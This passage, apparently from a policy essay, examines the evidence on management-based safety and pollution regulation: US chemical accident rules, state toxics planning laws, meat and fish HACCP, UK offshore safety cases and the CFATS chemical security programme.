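US regulators applied the same approach to chemical plants before they applied it to fish and meat processors. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) traces the American response. After another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, released a toxic chemical, Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments which dangerous chemicals they stored. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and caused over $1 billion in losses. The following year Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a rule protecting workers from such accidents and EPA to write one protecting the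 public.

OSHA's 1992 process safety management (PSM) standard and EPA's 1996 Risk Management Program (RMP) rule overlap so much that a company can run one system to satisfy both. EPA's rule adds duties that concern people outside the plant. A plant must estimate the consequences of a worst-case release, coordinate its emergency plans with local responders and keep a five-year history of accidents. It must also send EPA a summary, the risk management plan, at least every five years. The PSM standard does not require such a report, so OSHA does not learn through the standard how many accidents covered plants have.

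### One chlorine tank

A hypothetical plant makes bleach by feeding chlorine gas into a solution of caustic soda. It keeps 20,000 pounds of chlorine, well above the 1,500 pounds at which the PSM standard applies. If the caustic soda runs out, the chlorine has nothing to react with and escapes through a vent into a scrubber, a tower of caustic soda that can absorb stray gas for ten minutes. The plant's numbers are invented, but the duties described below come from the current text of the standard, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

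The plant starts with a process hazard analysis. A team with engineering and operating expertise, including at least one employee who knows this process, carries out the analysis using a recognised method. In a hazard and operability study, for example, the team goes through each pipe and vessel and considers what would happen if the flow stopped, doubled or reversed. Stopping the flow in the caustic line would release chlorine. The team finds that nothing would shut off the chlorine automatically, so it recommends a sensor that closes the chlorine valve when the caustic stops. The company must then set a schedule for acting on the recommendation and document how it was resolved. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

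Written operating procedures are meant to prevent operator mistakes, such as a new operator opening the valves in the wrong order. They cover the startup sequence (caustic before chlorine), the safe limits for flow and temperature, and the steps for an emergency shutdown. The company must certify every year that the procedures are current.

Next, suppose that orders rise and the manager wants to feed in chlorine 50% faster. The standard requires the company to review changes before it makes them, a process called management of change. The reviewers must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, and any new procedures or training it requires. In this plant, the scrubber could absorb chlorine for ten minutes at the old rate but only for 6 minutes 40 seconds at the new one. If operators need eight minutes to shut the line down by hand, the old rate left two minutes to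 spare, but the new one lets gas escape for 1 minute 20 seconds. The faster rate creates this danger even though nothing is broken and nobody has disobeyed a procedure. The original hazard analysis would not reveal the problem because the team assumed the old rate, and the next analysis could be years away. The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the original design specification, so a buyer who wrongly believes that a new valve meets the specification could skip the review.

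One night the sensor fails, but an operator notices and closes the valve by hand before any gas escapes. The plant must still start an incident investigation within 48 hours, because the rule also covers events that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. The investigators find that salt has clogged the sensor. The hazard analysis had listed the sensor as a safeguard, and this near miss is the first evidence that it doesn't work reliably.

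Finally, the company must audit its own compliance at least every three years. An auditor might find that nobody has tested the sensor since a technician left, or that 3 of the last 20 changes went ahead without a review. The audit catches practices that were sound when the plant adopted them but have gradually declined. The auditor can be an employee and only has to know the process. The company must keep its two most recent reports and document that it corrected any deficiencies.

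EPA's rule has three levels of requirements, according to the agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The strictest is essentially identical to the PSM standard. The middle level is meant largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses and leaves out several duties, including management of change. The lightest covers processes that have had no recent accident with off-site consequences and have no homes, schools or other public places within reach of a worst-case release.

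### What happened to accident rates

*Management-Based Regulation* cites an industry analysis in which damage claims at chemical companies fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. This is weak evidence that either rule worked, because most of that period came before the rules had much effect. The PSM standard required plants to finish a quarter of their initial hazard analyses by May 1994 and the rest by May 1997. The first risk management plans were not due at EPA until June 1999. If claims had fallen at a steady rate, they would have been down about 22% by 1992, before OSHA required anyone to complete an analysis. The choice of years may also matter, since a single explosion like the one in Pasadena can dominate a year's losses.

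OSHA also accepted hazard analyses that companies had completed since May 1987, which suggests it expected some companies to have started voluntarily. If so, voluntary improvements in management, rather than the rules, could have caused part of the fall.

The accident histories that plants had to file with EPA allow a better, though still rough, before-and-after test of what EPA's rule added at plants where the PSM standard often applied already. About 15,000 plants filed in 1999 and 2000, and about 12,000 in 2004 and 2005. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed the 10,446 plants that filed both times. Each filing covered the previous five years, so the first mostly described accidents before the June 1999 deadline and the second mostly described accidents after it.

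Reported accident rates fell significantly between the two filings. Almost all of the decline was in accidents that injured employees and contractors. The number of accidents with consequences outside the plant did not fall, even though the rule was meant mainly to protect the public. Accidents also did not become measurably less severe.

Worker injuries may really have fallen, perhaps because plants moved staff into protected control rooms or improved their maintenance. But plants may also have changed what they counted as a reportable injury. Kleindorfer and colleagues noted that this had happened in other OSHA injury data and concluded that it could explain some or all of the decline. Without the rule, though, accidents might have risen, because the plants were holding more hazardous chemicals by the second filing and the industry was producing more. There was no group of similar plants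 outside the rule to compare them with. The study had EPA funding and EPA engineers worked on it, yet it described the original estimates of the rule's benefits as "very optimistic".

The study's design may also have hidden a benefit. About 4,700 plants from the first filing were not in the group that Kleindorfer and colleagues followed. Some companies had cut their stocks below the reporting threshold, and some water treatment works had replaced chlorine gas with a safer disinfectant. Removing a chlorine tank makes a town safer, but a comparison of plants that stayed in the program misses that improvement. That gain came from companies' wish to escape the rule, though, not from the quality of their plans. Kleindorfer and colleagues were cautious about how much weight to give it, because some of the missing plants may have been required to file again and failed to do so.

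Comparing the United States with Europe doesn't help much either. The European Union's Seveso II Directive, adopted in 1996, also emphasises safety management. Plants in the American program reported about ten times as many accidents as those under the directive, but the program covered nearly five times as many plants and had a much lower threshold for reporting. One worker who needed medical treatment was enough in the United States, whereas the European threshold for injuries inside a plant was six people in hospital for at least a day.

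### Too few disasters to count

Even with perfect reporting, the rarity of fatal accidents would be a statistical problem. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) reports that about one in 900 of the 15,219 plants in EPA's database had a fatal accident between 1996 and 2000, which is about 17 plants.

Suppose a new rule prevents a quarter of these accidents, so that the expected number over the next five years falls from 17 to about 13. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about the square root of the expected number, so a period with 17 expected accidents could easily have 13 or 21 by chance. The difference between the two periods typically varies by √(17 + 13), or about 5.5, which is more than the 4 accidents the rule prevents. About one time in four, the second period would have at least as many fatal accidents as the first, even though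 the rule worked. Researchers would need more than 30 years of data from before the rule and as many from after it to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, and much else about the industry would change in that time.

The record of a single plant is even less informative. A plant ten times as dangerous as average would have about a 98% chance of going ten years without a fatal accident, so its managers could sincerely believe their plan was working.

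There is even less data on the largest disasters. If they happened once a decade on average and a rule halved that rate, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 37% to 61%. After ten years without a disaster, someone who at first thought the rule equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should be only about 62% confident that it halved the risk.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by counting smaller accidents. Over the same five years, about one plant in 28, or roughly 540 plants, had an accident that injured someone. If a rule cut that number by a quarter, the drop of about 135 would be far larger than the typical chance variation of about 31. This is why a study of 10,446 plants could detect a change in worker injuries but might miss a modest improvement in rarer kinds of accident. But counts of smaller accidents are more easily distorted by changes in reporting,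 and they are useful for judging a rule against disasters only if smaller accidents and disasters rise and fall together.

Many safety practitioners explain the disappointing accident figures differently. They think good management does prevent disasters, but the rules failed to make companies adopt it. This is plausible and fits what inspectors found in food plants. But Elliott and colleagues point out that to test it, researchers must first define effective management without referring to accidents. Otherwise, people can take any accident as proof that the management was ineffective.

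### Texas City

Managers also have few disasters to learn from, so many companies track ordinary workplace injuries, which happen more often, on the theory that a careful company is careful about everything. Elliott and colleagues tested this theory by matching 1,086 plants in EPA's accident database to their OSHA injury records.

Average injury rates differed in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted, because plants do different kinds of work. Plants that had suffered a serious accident, meaning one that caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage, averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. Plants without one averaged 3.46. Poultry processors have many everyday injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few everyday injuries and very large stocks.

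To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each plant a hazard score. For every listed chemical, they counted how many times the reporting threshold would have to double to reach the plant's largest stock, and added the results. A plant holding one chemical at eight times its threshold scores 3. Among plants with similar scores, they found no statistically significant relationship between everyday injuries and serious accidents. Only 53 of the matched plants had suffered a serious accident, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. It does show that a low injury rate is weak evidence that a plant will avoid serious accidents.

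In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. OSHA's standard had applied to the petroleum industry since 1992. An independent panel that reviewed BP's American refineries found that the company had emphasised personal safety and significantly improved it. But BP took its falling injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. This contributed to "a false sense of confidence that BP was properly addressing process safety risks", according to the panel's report, which Elliott and colleagues quote. They suggest that similar complacency may have preceded a catastrophic fire at an Esso plant in Longford, Australia, which otherwise had an excellent safety record.

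Managers also have a financial reason to focus on injury rates rather than major hazards. Fewer injuries quickly reduce what a company pays in workers' compensation, whereas preventing an explosion that might never have happened brings no visible saving. The PSM standard does little to correct this, because it doesn't require companies to measure how well they control major hazards. They could do so with records they must already keep, by counting overdue equipment tests, unresolved recommendations and changes made without a review. These counts would warn the bleach plant's managers of dangers that its injury rate could not reveal. But if bonuses or penalties depended on the counts, managers could easily manipulate them, for example by marking a recommendation as resolved without fixing anything.

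### Hazards outside the lists

OSHA and EPA decide which plants need a plan mainly by listing chemicals and setting a threshold quantity for each, so companies and inspectors can easily tell whether a rule applies. But a dangerous substance that is not listed may fall under neither rule.

Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, has caused deadly explosions but is not on OSHA's or EPA's list of regulated chemicals. Kleindorfer and colleagues' history of the industry includes two of these accidents. In 1921, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate destroyed a chemical works at Oppau, Germany, killing 430 people. In 1947, a ship carrying ammonium nitrate exploded in a port on Galveston Bay, Texas, killing nearly 600. OSHA's list, as published in the eCFR, does include ammonium perchlorate and ammonium permanganate. EPA's list consists of 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, whereas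 ammonium nitrate is dangerous because it can explode.

This gap could matter because farm suppliers were the largest group in EPA's database in 2000, at 28% of the plants. A supplier that stored both ammonia and ammonium nitrate could have a complete plan for the ammonia and none for the nitrate. The Clean Air Act puts a general duty on facilities to manage chemicals safely, but that duty alone does not produce a written hazard analysis that an inspector can read. The weakness resembles the one with methylmercury in fish, except that the omission is in the rule itself rather than in the agency's guidance.

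If the lists were extended, small businesses would have to analyse hazards that may be minor at their sites, and agencies that already struggle to inspect thousands of plants would have more to inspect. OSHA has also chosen to exempt retail facilities, remote sites where nobody normally works, and some flammable liquids in ordinary storage tanks. A regulator could instead require every company to search for serious hazards, listed or not, but inspectors would then have to decide which omissions were unreasonable.

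### EPA's rule since 2017

EPA has rewritten its rule repeatedly without settling whether the original worked. In January 2017, following an executive order on chemical safety, the agency required some plants to study safer technologies, investigate the root causes of accidents and hire outside auditors. It rescinded most of the new prevention duties in 2019. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) brought many of them back and added others. These amendments took effect on 10 May 2024 (Vinson & Elkins, *EPA Finalizes Revisions to Risk Management Program (RMP) Regulations*), but companies had three years to comply with many of the requirements (ArentFox Schiff, *EPA Finalizes Changes to the Clean Air Act's Risk Management Program*).

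The reversal began before those three years were up. EPA formally announced on 12 March 2025 that it was reconsidering the amendments, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. On 24 February 2026, it proposed to rescind or scale back much of what it had added in 2024. It accepted comments until 11 May, and its web page *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, last updated on 3 August 2026, still describes the revision as a proposal.

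In its 2026 proposal, EPA estimates that the changes would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year, roughly $168 million of it from no longer having to implement safer technologies. EPA would still require an initial study of safer alternatives for new processes at the strictest level. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the agency would drop an implementation mandate and keep part of the planning mandate, so companies could decline to adopt any safer technology that does not pay for itself.

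A much cheaper provision would also be repealed. The 2024 amendments required plants to explain in their risk management plans why they had declined certain safety recommendations, for example about floods, power failures or the location of buildings. EPA estimates that this costs about $130,000 a year for all plants together. The explanations partly address the problem of companies keeping quiet about hazards that are expensive to fix, since a regulator could see what a plant had found and chosen not to fix. Plants could still avoid explaining a recommendation by never recording it in the analysis.

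EPA justifies the proposal partly by saying it lacks specific data showing that the duties it wants to remove have reduced, or would reduce, accidental releases. For many of the 2024 requirements, such data could hardly exist yet, because plants did not have to comply until 2027. Even after that, a modest reduction in serious accidents could take decades to detect. Because of the same uncertainty, EPA cannot show that removing the duties would be safe. It must therefore rely largely on its judgement of whether the required analyses and safeguards make sense, and of who should bear the consequences if that judgement is wrong.

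## What do comparisons between regulated and unregulated plants show?

Toxic pollution is easier to study than chemical accidents because factories release it all the time and have to report how much. The 1986 law that made companies tell local emergency planners about their chemicals also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database. Manufacturing plants that use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report each year how many pounds of it they released to air, water and land. Researchers can use these reports to follow thousands of plants for years and compare those that had to plan with those that did not.

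### Fourteen states with planning rules

During the 1990s, fourteen states adopted rules that made plants review how they used toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The rules did not limit releases or prescribe equipment. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to see whether plants under these rules changed more than plants elsewhere. The approach is similar to that of the juice study but uses far more data.

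Plants that were required to plan cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants that were not. Coglianese and Nash report this figure in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, citing a companion chapter by Bennear. The regulated plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less waste, for example by changing a raw material, instead of treating it afterwards.

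*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011) followed 7,157 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003. They released about 252,000 pounds a year on average, so a cut of 60,000 pounds would be nearly a quarter of the average plant's releases. But Bui's plants are not the same as Bennear's, and an average in pounds can depend on a few very large polluters. If one plant in a hundred cut its releases by 6 million pounds and the other 99 did nothing, the average cut would still be 60,000 pounds. In Bui's data, plants in one group of states became dirtier on average after their states began pollution prevention programmes, and she traced this to just 15 plants.

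In a review of *Leveraging the Private Sector*, the book that contains the companion chapter, Speir doubted that the rules had caused the falls in releases at all. The states with planning rules already had lower releases before the rules took effect.

A lower starting point does not by itself invalidate the result. Suppose plants in planning states start at 100,000 pounds, plants elsewhere start at 200,000, and all cut releases by 20% for reasons unrelated to planning. Releases fall by 20,000 pounds in the first group and 40,000 in the second, so a comparison in pounds would make the rules look harmful. The lower start is a serious problem if releases in the planning states were already falling faster, perhaps because people there cared more about pollution. This may have happened in Massachusetts, where campaigners looked strong enough to win bans on many chemicals and could have frightened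 companies into using less of them even if no planning law had passed. Bennear, writing a year after the book appeared, still concluded that the rules had a measurable positive effect.

The other worry is that plants report their own releases, so a plant can make its figures look better without polluting less. Suppose the reporting threshold for each of two solvents is 10,000 pounds, and a plant that uses 12,000 pounds of the first switches to 8,000 pounds of the first and 6,000 of the second. It now uses more solvent in total but doesn't have to report either one. Bennear examined whether plants under the rules reported fewer chemicals, which would reveal this kind of switch. But counting chemicals would not detect a plant that under-reported how much of a chemical it released.

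### How much a comparison group changes the answer

Bui studied 38 state programmes that offered plants technical advice, education, grants or awards, or that charged fees for filing reports and penalties for failing to file. These programmes are broader than planning rules, so the results don't measure the effect of a planning mandate. Her results are still useful because she used the same database, and they show how misleading a simple before-and-after figure can be.

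The average plant in Bui's data released about 388,000 pounds a year before its state adopted a programme and about 233,000 afterwards, a fall of 40%. But releases were falling in most places anyway, as technology improved and other regulations took effect. Once she allowed for changes common to all plants and for lasting differences between them, the effect of adoption was about 11.5%, roughly 70% smaller than the original figure. For chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act did not already regulate, it was 12.4%. Nobody made a similar correction to the falls in foodborne illness after HACCP or in chemical companies' damage claims.

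Bui also credits the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 with cutting average releases by 65% to 76%, which is hard to believe. The Act applied to the whole country at once, so there were no plants outside it to compare. Average releases in her data fell by about 66% over the whole period, so if her estimate were right, state programmes, new technology and other laws would explain almost none of the fall.

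The effect of the state programmes also varied, from about 23% in states that adopted them before 1990 to about 5%, which was not statistically significant, in states that adopted them later. Bui suspects that know-how spread from the early states, so plants in the later ones had already made the easy improvements when their own programmes began. In a revised version of the study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) tested for this among nearly 6,500 plants and found that information spread mainly within industries, not between neighbouring states. They put the overall effect of state programmes at 11% to 15%.

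Comparisons like Bennear's may understate the effect of planning if unregulated plants copy some ideas from regulated ones. Suppose a rule cuts releases by 20% at the plants it covers, and copying cuts them by 8% at other plants in the same industry. The comparison would show an effect of only about 12%.

However, the evidence for the 23% figure is weaker than it looks. Bui's data start in 1988, but the first state programme dates from 1984, so some plants have no data from before adoption. Only 9,077 of her 114,512 yearly records, about 8%, come from before a state adopted its programme. The estimate for the early states must therefore depend largely on those that adopted just before 1990, which have only a year or so of earlier data. To test whether the result was a coincidence, Bui gave plants in the later states a false adoption date and found no effect. But the true date had no significant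 effect in those states either, so the test was very unlikely to find one, whether or not the 23% figure was a coincidence.

Bui's findings on fees and penalties matter for Bennear's result because they suggest that reported releases can change when pollution doesn't. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, which Bui attributes to plants under-reporting less because they expected more scrutiny, not to more pollution. Penalties for failing to report lowered releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. A planning rule could distort the figures in either direction. Plants that have to study their chemicals may discover releases they had been missing, which would hide some of the rule's benefit, while plants that want to show progress may report the lowest estimate they can defend.

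### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is the simplest case of a rule that requires firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. In the decision model described earlier, such a rule is enough only when firms would profit from acting on what they find. The evidence that the Act worked this way is the survey in which about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of their projects.

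That figure comes from an evaluation by Becker and Geiser (1997), in *Evaluating Progress*. The agencies that run the programme began the evaluation in 1995, although independent contractors carried out three of its main studies. For the *Survey Evaluation of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program* (1997), the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), which is part of the programme, hired the consultancy Abt Associates to survey the firms. Using an outside contractor gives some protection against a flattering result, but the survey still relied on what firms reported about themselves.

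Firms' annual reports to the state show that between 1990 and 1995 they cut their use of the listed chemicals by 20% and their toxic waste by 30%, after adjusting for changes in production. About 450 of the 943 firms that had taken part left the programme, mostly because they had cut back or stopped using the listed chemicals. Planning cannot explain all of these changes, because the plans that 580 facilities prepared in 1994 could have affected only the last part of the period.

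Along with the law, Massachusetts set up an office of technical assistance as well as the institute, so firms could get advice on the plans they had to write. Bui and Kapon found that technical assistance reduced releases of chemicals that conventional regulation did not already cover. If other states with planning rules also offered more advice than states without them, the advice could explain some of the effect that Bennear found. This distinction matters a lot in practice because a state can offer advice without requiring firms to plan.

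### What the projects achieved

Planning can reduce pollution only if firms then change something. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues estimated the effect of such changes from 334,000 source reduction projects that 21,550 facilities reported between 1991 and 2012. They compared releases of each project's target chemical with releases of other chemicals at the same plant, and separately with releases of the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of its target chemical by 9% to 16% in the first year.

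This is reassuring about the mechanism, but it also limits how much planning is likely to achieve. Suppose a typical project cuts releases by 12% and a planning rule leads one plant in ten to carry out a project it would otherwise have skipped. Average releases would then fall by only about 1.2%. For a 12% fall, the rule would have to lead every plant to carry out an extra project covering all its chemicals. A 25% fall would take several such projects in a row, or much larger changes at the biggest polluters.

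The effects also varied a lot by type of project. Changing raw materials cut releases substantially, while inventory control, such as better labelling and using stock before it expires, had no detectable effect. A regulator that counted completed projects would credit both kinds equally. Even the measured reductions may be somewhat overstated. When a plant replaces one listed chemical with another, it releases less of the first and more of the second, so comparing the two would exaggerate the benefit.

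### Why some efforts changed little

Planning seems to work best on cheap improvements that a plant manager controls. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of about 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted formal environmental management systems because their customers demanded it. The adopters reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than facilities with neither a system nor a demand for one, but did not differ significantly on other measures. As Speir points out, the survey measured managers' impressions of whether things had improved. The pattern is still plausible, because staff can fix a leak or sort waste on their own authority, whereas cutting air and water pollution often requires equipment that head office has to pay for.

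A study of fourteen pulp mills, which Speir also discusses, found the same limit. Mills whose managers were most committed to the environment discharged only a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills whose managers complied reluctantly. But the industry's largest gains over time came when governments tightened their standards. Management explained much of the difference between mills, but requiring a plan does not necessarily make managers committed. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise suggested that firms usually adopt formal management systems because of other factors, which could also lead them to improve without such systems.

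Voluntary programmes have a weaker record than Bennear's compulsory rules. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a programme that the EPA launched with the industry in 1998. Their environmental performance looked much better than in 1992, but many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. *Motivating without Mandates*, a later review of such schemes by Coglianese and Nash, concludes that when researchers find an effect, it is usually small. Part of the difference may be that firms volunteer when they have already done the work or expect it to be easy, while a mandate also reaches firms that would never have looked for improvements.

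Compulsory planning can also become less effective if firms stop expecting consequences. Bui found that the effects of some programmes faded over the years, and she suggests that plants responded at first because they feared stricter regulation, which mostly did not arrive. Enforcement also seems to have mattered in the clean-up of the Charles River in Boston. The EPA set a public goal of making the lower river fit for fishing and swimming by 2005, and water quality improved. Researchers who studied the project attributed much of the improvement to inspections and enforcement under existing pollution laws, which EPA staff pursued harder because they had a goal to meet.

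## What happened where permission to operate depended on an approved plan?

Most management-based rules let firms start work before any official has judged their plans. Four regimes came closer to a licence. They covered US meat plants, Canadian fish processors, British offshore oil and gas installations, and US plants holding chemicals that terrorists might want to steal or release. Some could stop a firm from operating until it had permission, and others let it keep operating while it waited.

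### Meat plants and the grant of inspection

For a US meat plant, the grant of federal inspection works as a licence. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, requires a plant to have written sanitation and recall procedures, a hazard analysis and a HACCP plan before FSIS grants inspection. The plant must also validate the plan, and some of the evidence can only come from production, so FSIS first issues a conditional grant of at most 90 days, during which the plant must finish validating. Before it opens, a new sausage maker can cite published research that a certain temperature kills *Salmonella*, but it has to run its own oven to show that the coldest sausage on the rack reaches that temperature.

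The grant depends on having a plan, but FSIS doesn't approve the plan's contents in advance and couldn't quickly check them afterwards. In 2002, officials in its two largest district offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the HACCP plans in their areas, according to GAO figures that Coglianese and Lazer quote in *Management-Based Regulation*. A plant could therefore operate for years under a plan that no qualified reviewer had read. Coglianese and Lazer worried that plants would either be stuck with their old plans until the agency caught up, or change them and wait years for a review.

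FSIS leaves much of the updating of plans to the plants. In its guide for applicants, FSIS (2020) explains that when a problem arises that the plan did not cover, a trained person must reassess the plan and decide whether to add the new hazard.

FSIS suspends inspection by ceasing to assign inspectors to all or part of a plant, which must then stop production there. It can do this without warning if, for instance, the plant has shipped adulterated meat or has no HACCP plan. When a plan exists but keeps failing, the agency normally gives notice first and lets the plant respond. To withdraw a plant's grant of inspection permanently, it must go through a formal legal proceeding. GAO found in 2002 that officials often put suspensions on hold, perhaps because a suspension can cost a plant its whole income. If owners expect to reopen the same day, the threat of suspension deters them much less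 than the regulation suggests.

### Why Canada approved fish plans and the United States did not

Canadian fish processors had to get their HACCP plans approved before using them, whereas an FDA inspector normally first saw a plan at a plant that was already selling fish.

Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money. Suppose an agency oversees 4,000 plants, an inspection takes one day of staff time and a plan review takes three. Inspecting every plant once a year takes 4,000 days, and approving every plan in the first year adds 12,000. The agency would need four times as many staff that year, or plants would have to wait for approval. The explanation is plausible given how few inspections the FDA could manage, although Coglianese and Lazer infer it from the agencies' circumstances.

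If processors had needed an FDA-approved plan before selling fish, the many that had no plan would have been breaking a much clearer rule, and the applications would have given the FDA the list of processors it lacked. But approval would not have solved the problem with mercury, because a reviewer who followed the FDA's own advice would have approved plans that left mercury out.

Both countries required HACCP plans for fish, but only one approved them in advance. Researchers could have tested the effect of approval by comparing contamination in fish from each country before and after the rules began. Coglianese and Lazer compare only the two countries' procedures.

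### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

The British offshore regime is the closest of the four to a true licence. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Fuel had leaked from a faulty flange on a pump that workers restarted after maintenance, according to *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. Detailed rules already covered British platforms, but they encouraged companies to follow them to the letter and gave them little reason to study the dangers of their own installations. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a different approach in 1990 and led the government to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

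The new regulations took effect in May 1993. They required a separate safety case for every platform and drilling rig, and HSE's Offshore Safety Division would assess each one. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a safety case had to demonstrate that the company had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that the risk to people from major accidents was as low as reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, operating without an accepted safety case was illegal.

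"Reasonably practicable" means that a company can leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a company estimates that its platform has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 people. That is an average of 0.1 deaths a year, or 2 over the platform's 20-year life. A £3 million blast wall that halved the risk would save one life on average, and the company would struggle to justify leaving it out.

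But if the company put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the same wall would cost £30 million for each life saved, and the company could argue against building it. As with chemical plants, years without an accident would not show which estimate was right, so a reviewer at HSE would have to judge the reasoning behind the number. Many managers in HSE's survey found such calculations useful for ranking risks, but some doubted how far the estimates of likely deaths could be trusted. The calculations were also often the only part of the safety case that companies gave to outside contractors.

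By the deadline HSE had assessed and accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Refusal may never have been a realistic option, since it would have shut down a valuable platform. However, HSE accepted many of the cases only after the operator committed to a major programme of improvements, so the need for acceptance probably gave it real bargaining power. Because those improvements were still to come, some installations were not yet as safe as their safety cases promised when HSE accepted the cases.

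HSE estimated that complying with the regulations would cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range it had forecast. That is very roughly £5 million to £6 million for each accepted case, including physical work on the installations.

### Did the safety cases make platforms safer?

The most impressive figure from the early years is a fall of about 70% in the average risk to an individual worker. HSE based it on a sample of the operating companies' own risk calculations, not on accident counts. The companies had an obvious reason to calculate a low risk because they needed their safety cases accepted. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much safety improved, though the improvement may still have been large.

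HSE also hired Aberdeen University to ask 21 companies what had changed their safety management. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced it. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. The two influences are hard to separate because the regulations put some of the report's main recommendations into law. Managers generally supported safety cases, but many thought the process was too bureaucratic. One complained of having to produce separate cases for installations with identical designs.

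Acheampong and colleagues offer better evidence on outcomes because they studied oil and gas leaks instead of managers' opinions. A leak that ignites can cause another disaster like Piper Alpha, so leaks are a more relevant warning sign than falls and cut fingers. Between 1995 and 2011, leaks fell by a statistically significant amount across the industry. The decline remained after Acheampong and colleagues allowed for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, and for changes in production and oil prices.

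The main weakness is that the study begins in 1995, the year the transition to the new regime ended, so it has no data from before the safety cases. It also has no comparison group of similar platforms that did not need them. Better equipment could have reduced leaks over those sixteen years under any regime, and Acheampong and colleagues credit companies' commitment as well as the regulator's. The result is consistent with safety cases working, but it can't show how much of the improvement they caused, let alone how much came from requiring HSE to accept them.

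This lack of evidence is a general problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at the University of York, found a large literature on how to write and review safety cases but very little on whether they work. Wilkinson, who defends safety cases, concedes that there is no rigorous body of evidence. He points out that major accidents are rare and that safety cases are only one of many influences on them.

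The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had worked on the aircraft's safety case in 2004 and 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review of the disaster, said their work produced a large amount of paper that declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. He blamed a culture of "paper safety". The documents were long and obscure, the people who operated the aircraft had too little input, and auditors checked only that the process had taken place.

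Haddon-Cave also criticised the starting assumption that the aircraft was safe. Someone asked to prove that an aircraft is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead.

The Nimrod case applies only partly to the North Sea, because the armed forces both flew the aircraft and ran the regime that was supposed to check it, whereas HSE was independent of the oil companies. Wilkinson argues that experienced practitioners already understand the usual criticisms and that mature regimes such as Britain's have mostly dealt with them. That may be right, but a long, well-presented document can also mislead an independent reviewer, particularly if the only other evidence is the company's own calculations.

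### The chemical security backlog

The US Department of Homeland Security began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme (CFATS) in 2007. A plant with more than a threshold amount of any of 322 chemicals had to report its stocks to the department. A plant the department considered high-risk had to analyse its vulnerabilities and submit a site security plan. The plan had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security, but the plant could choose how to meet them. Officials reviewed the plan on paper, then inspected the site and decided whether to approve the plan. They could reject it if the plant failed to correct the plan's deficiencies.

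By November 2011, more than four years after the programme began, the department had not approved a single plan. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) describes what went wrong. Reviewers had no guidance on how to judge the plans, so they treated the 18 standards as detailed requirements, even though plants were meant to choose their own measures. The department then tried a more flexible review in which different specialists read parts of each plan in turn, and thousands of plans had to pass through one final reviewer.

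From July 2012, teams of specialists reviewed plans together. By the end of the year they had approved 18, all with conditions because the department had not settled how plants should check staff for links to terrorism. Officials expected to approve 30 to 40 plans a month from then on, but about 3,120 were still waiting for a review to begin. GAO estimated from these figures that the reviews would take another seven to nine years. The department had already devoted about $442 million to the programme and had authority for 242 full-time posts, although the money also paid for screening about 40,000 plants.

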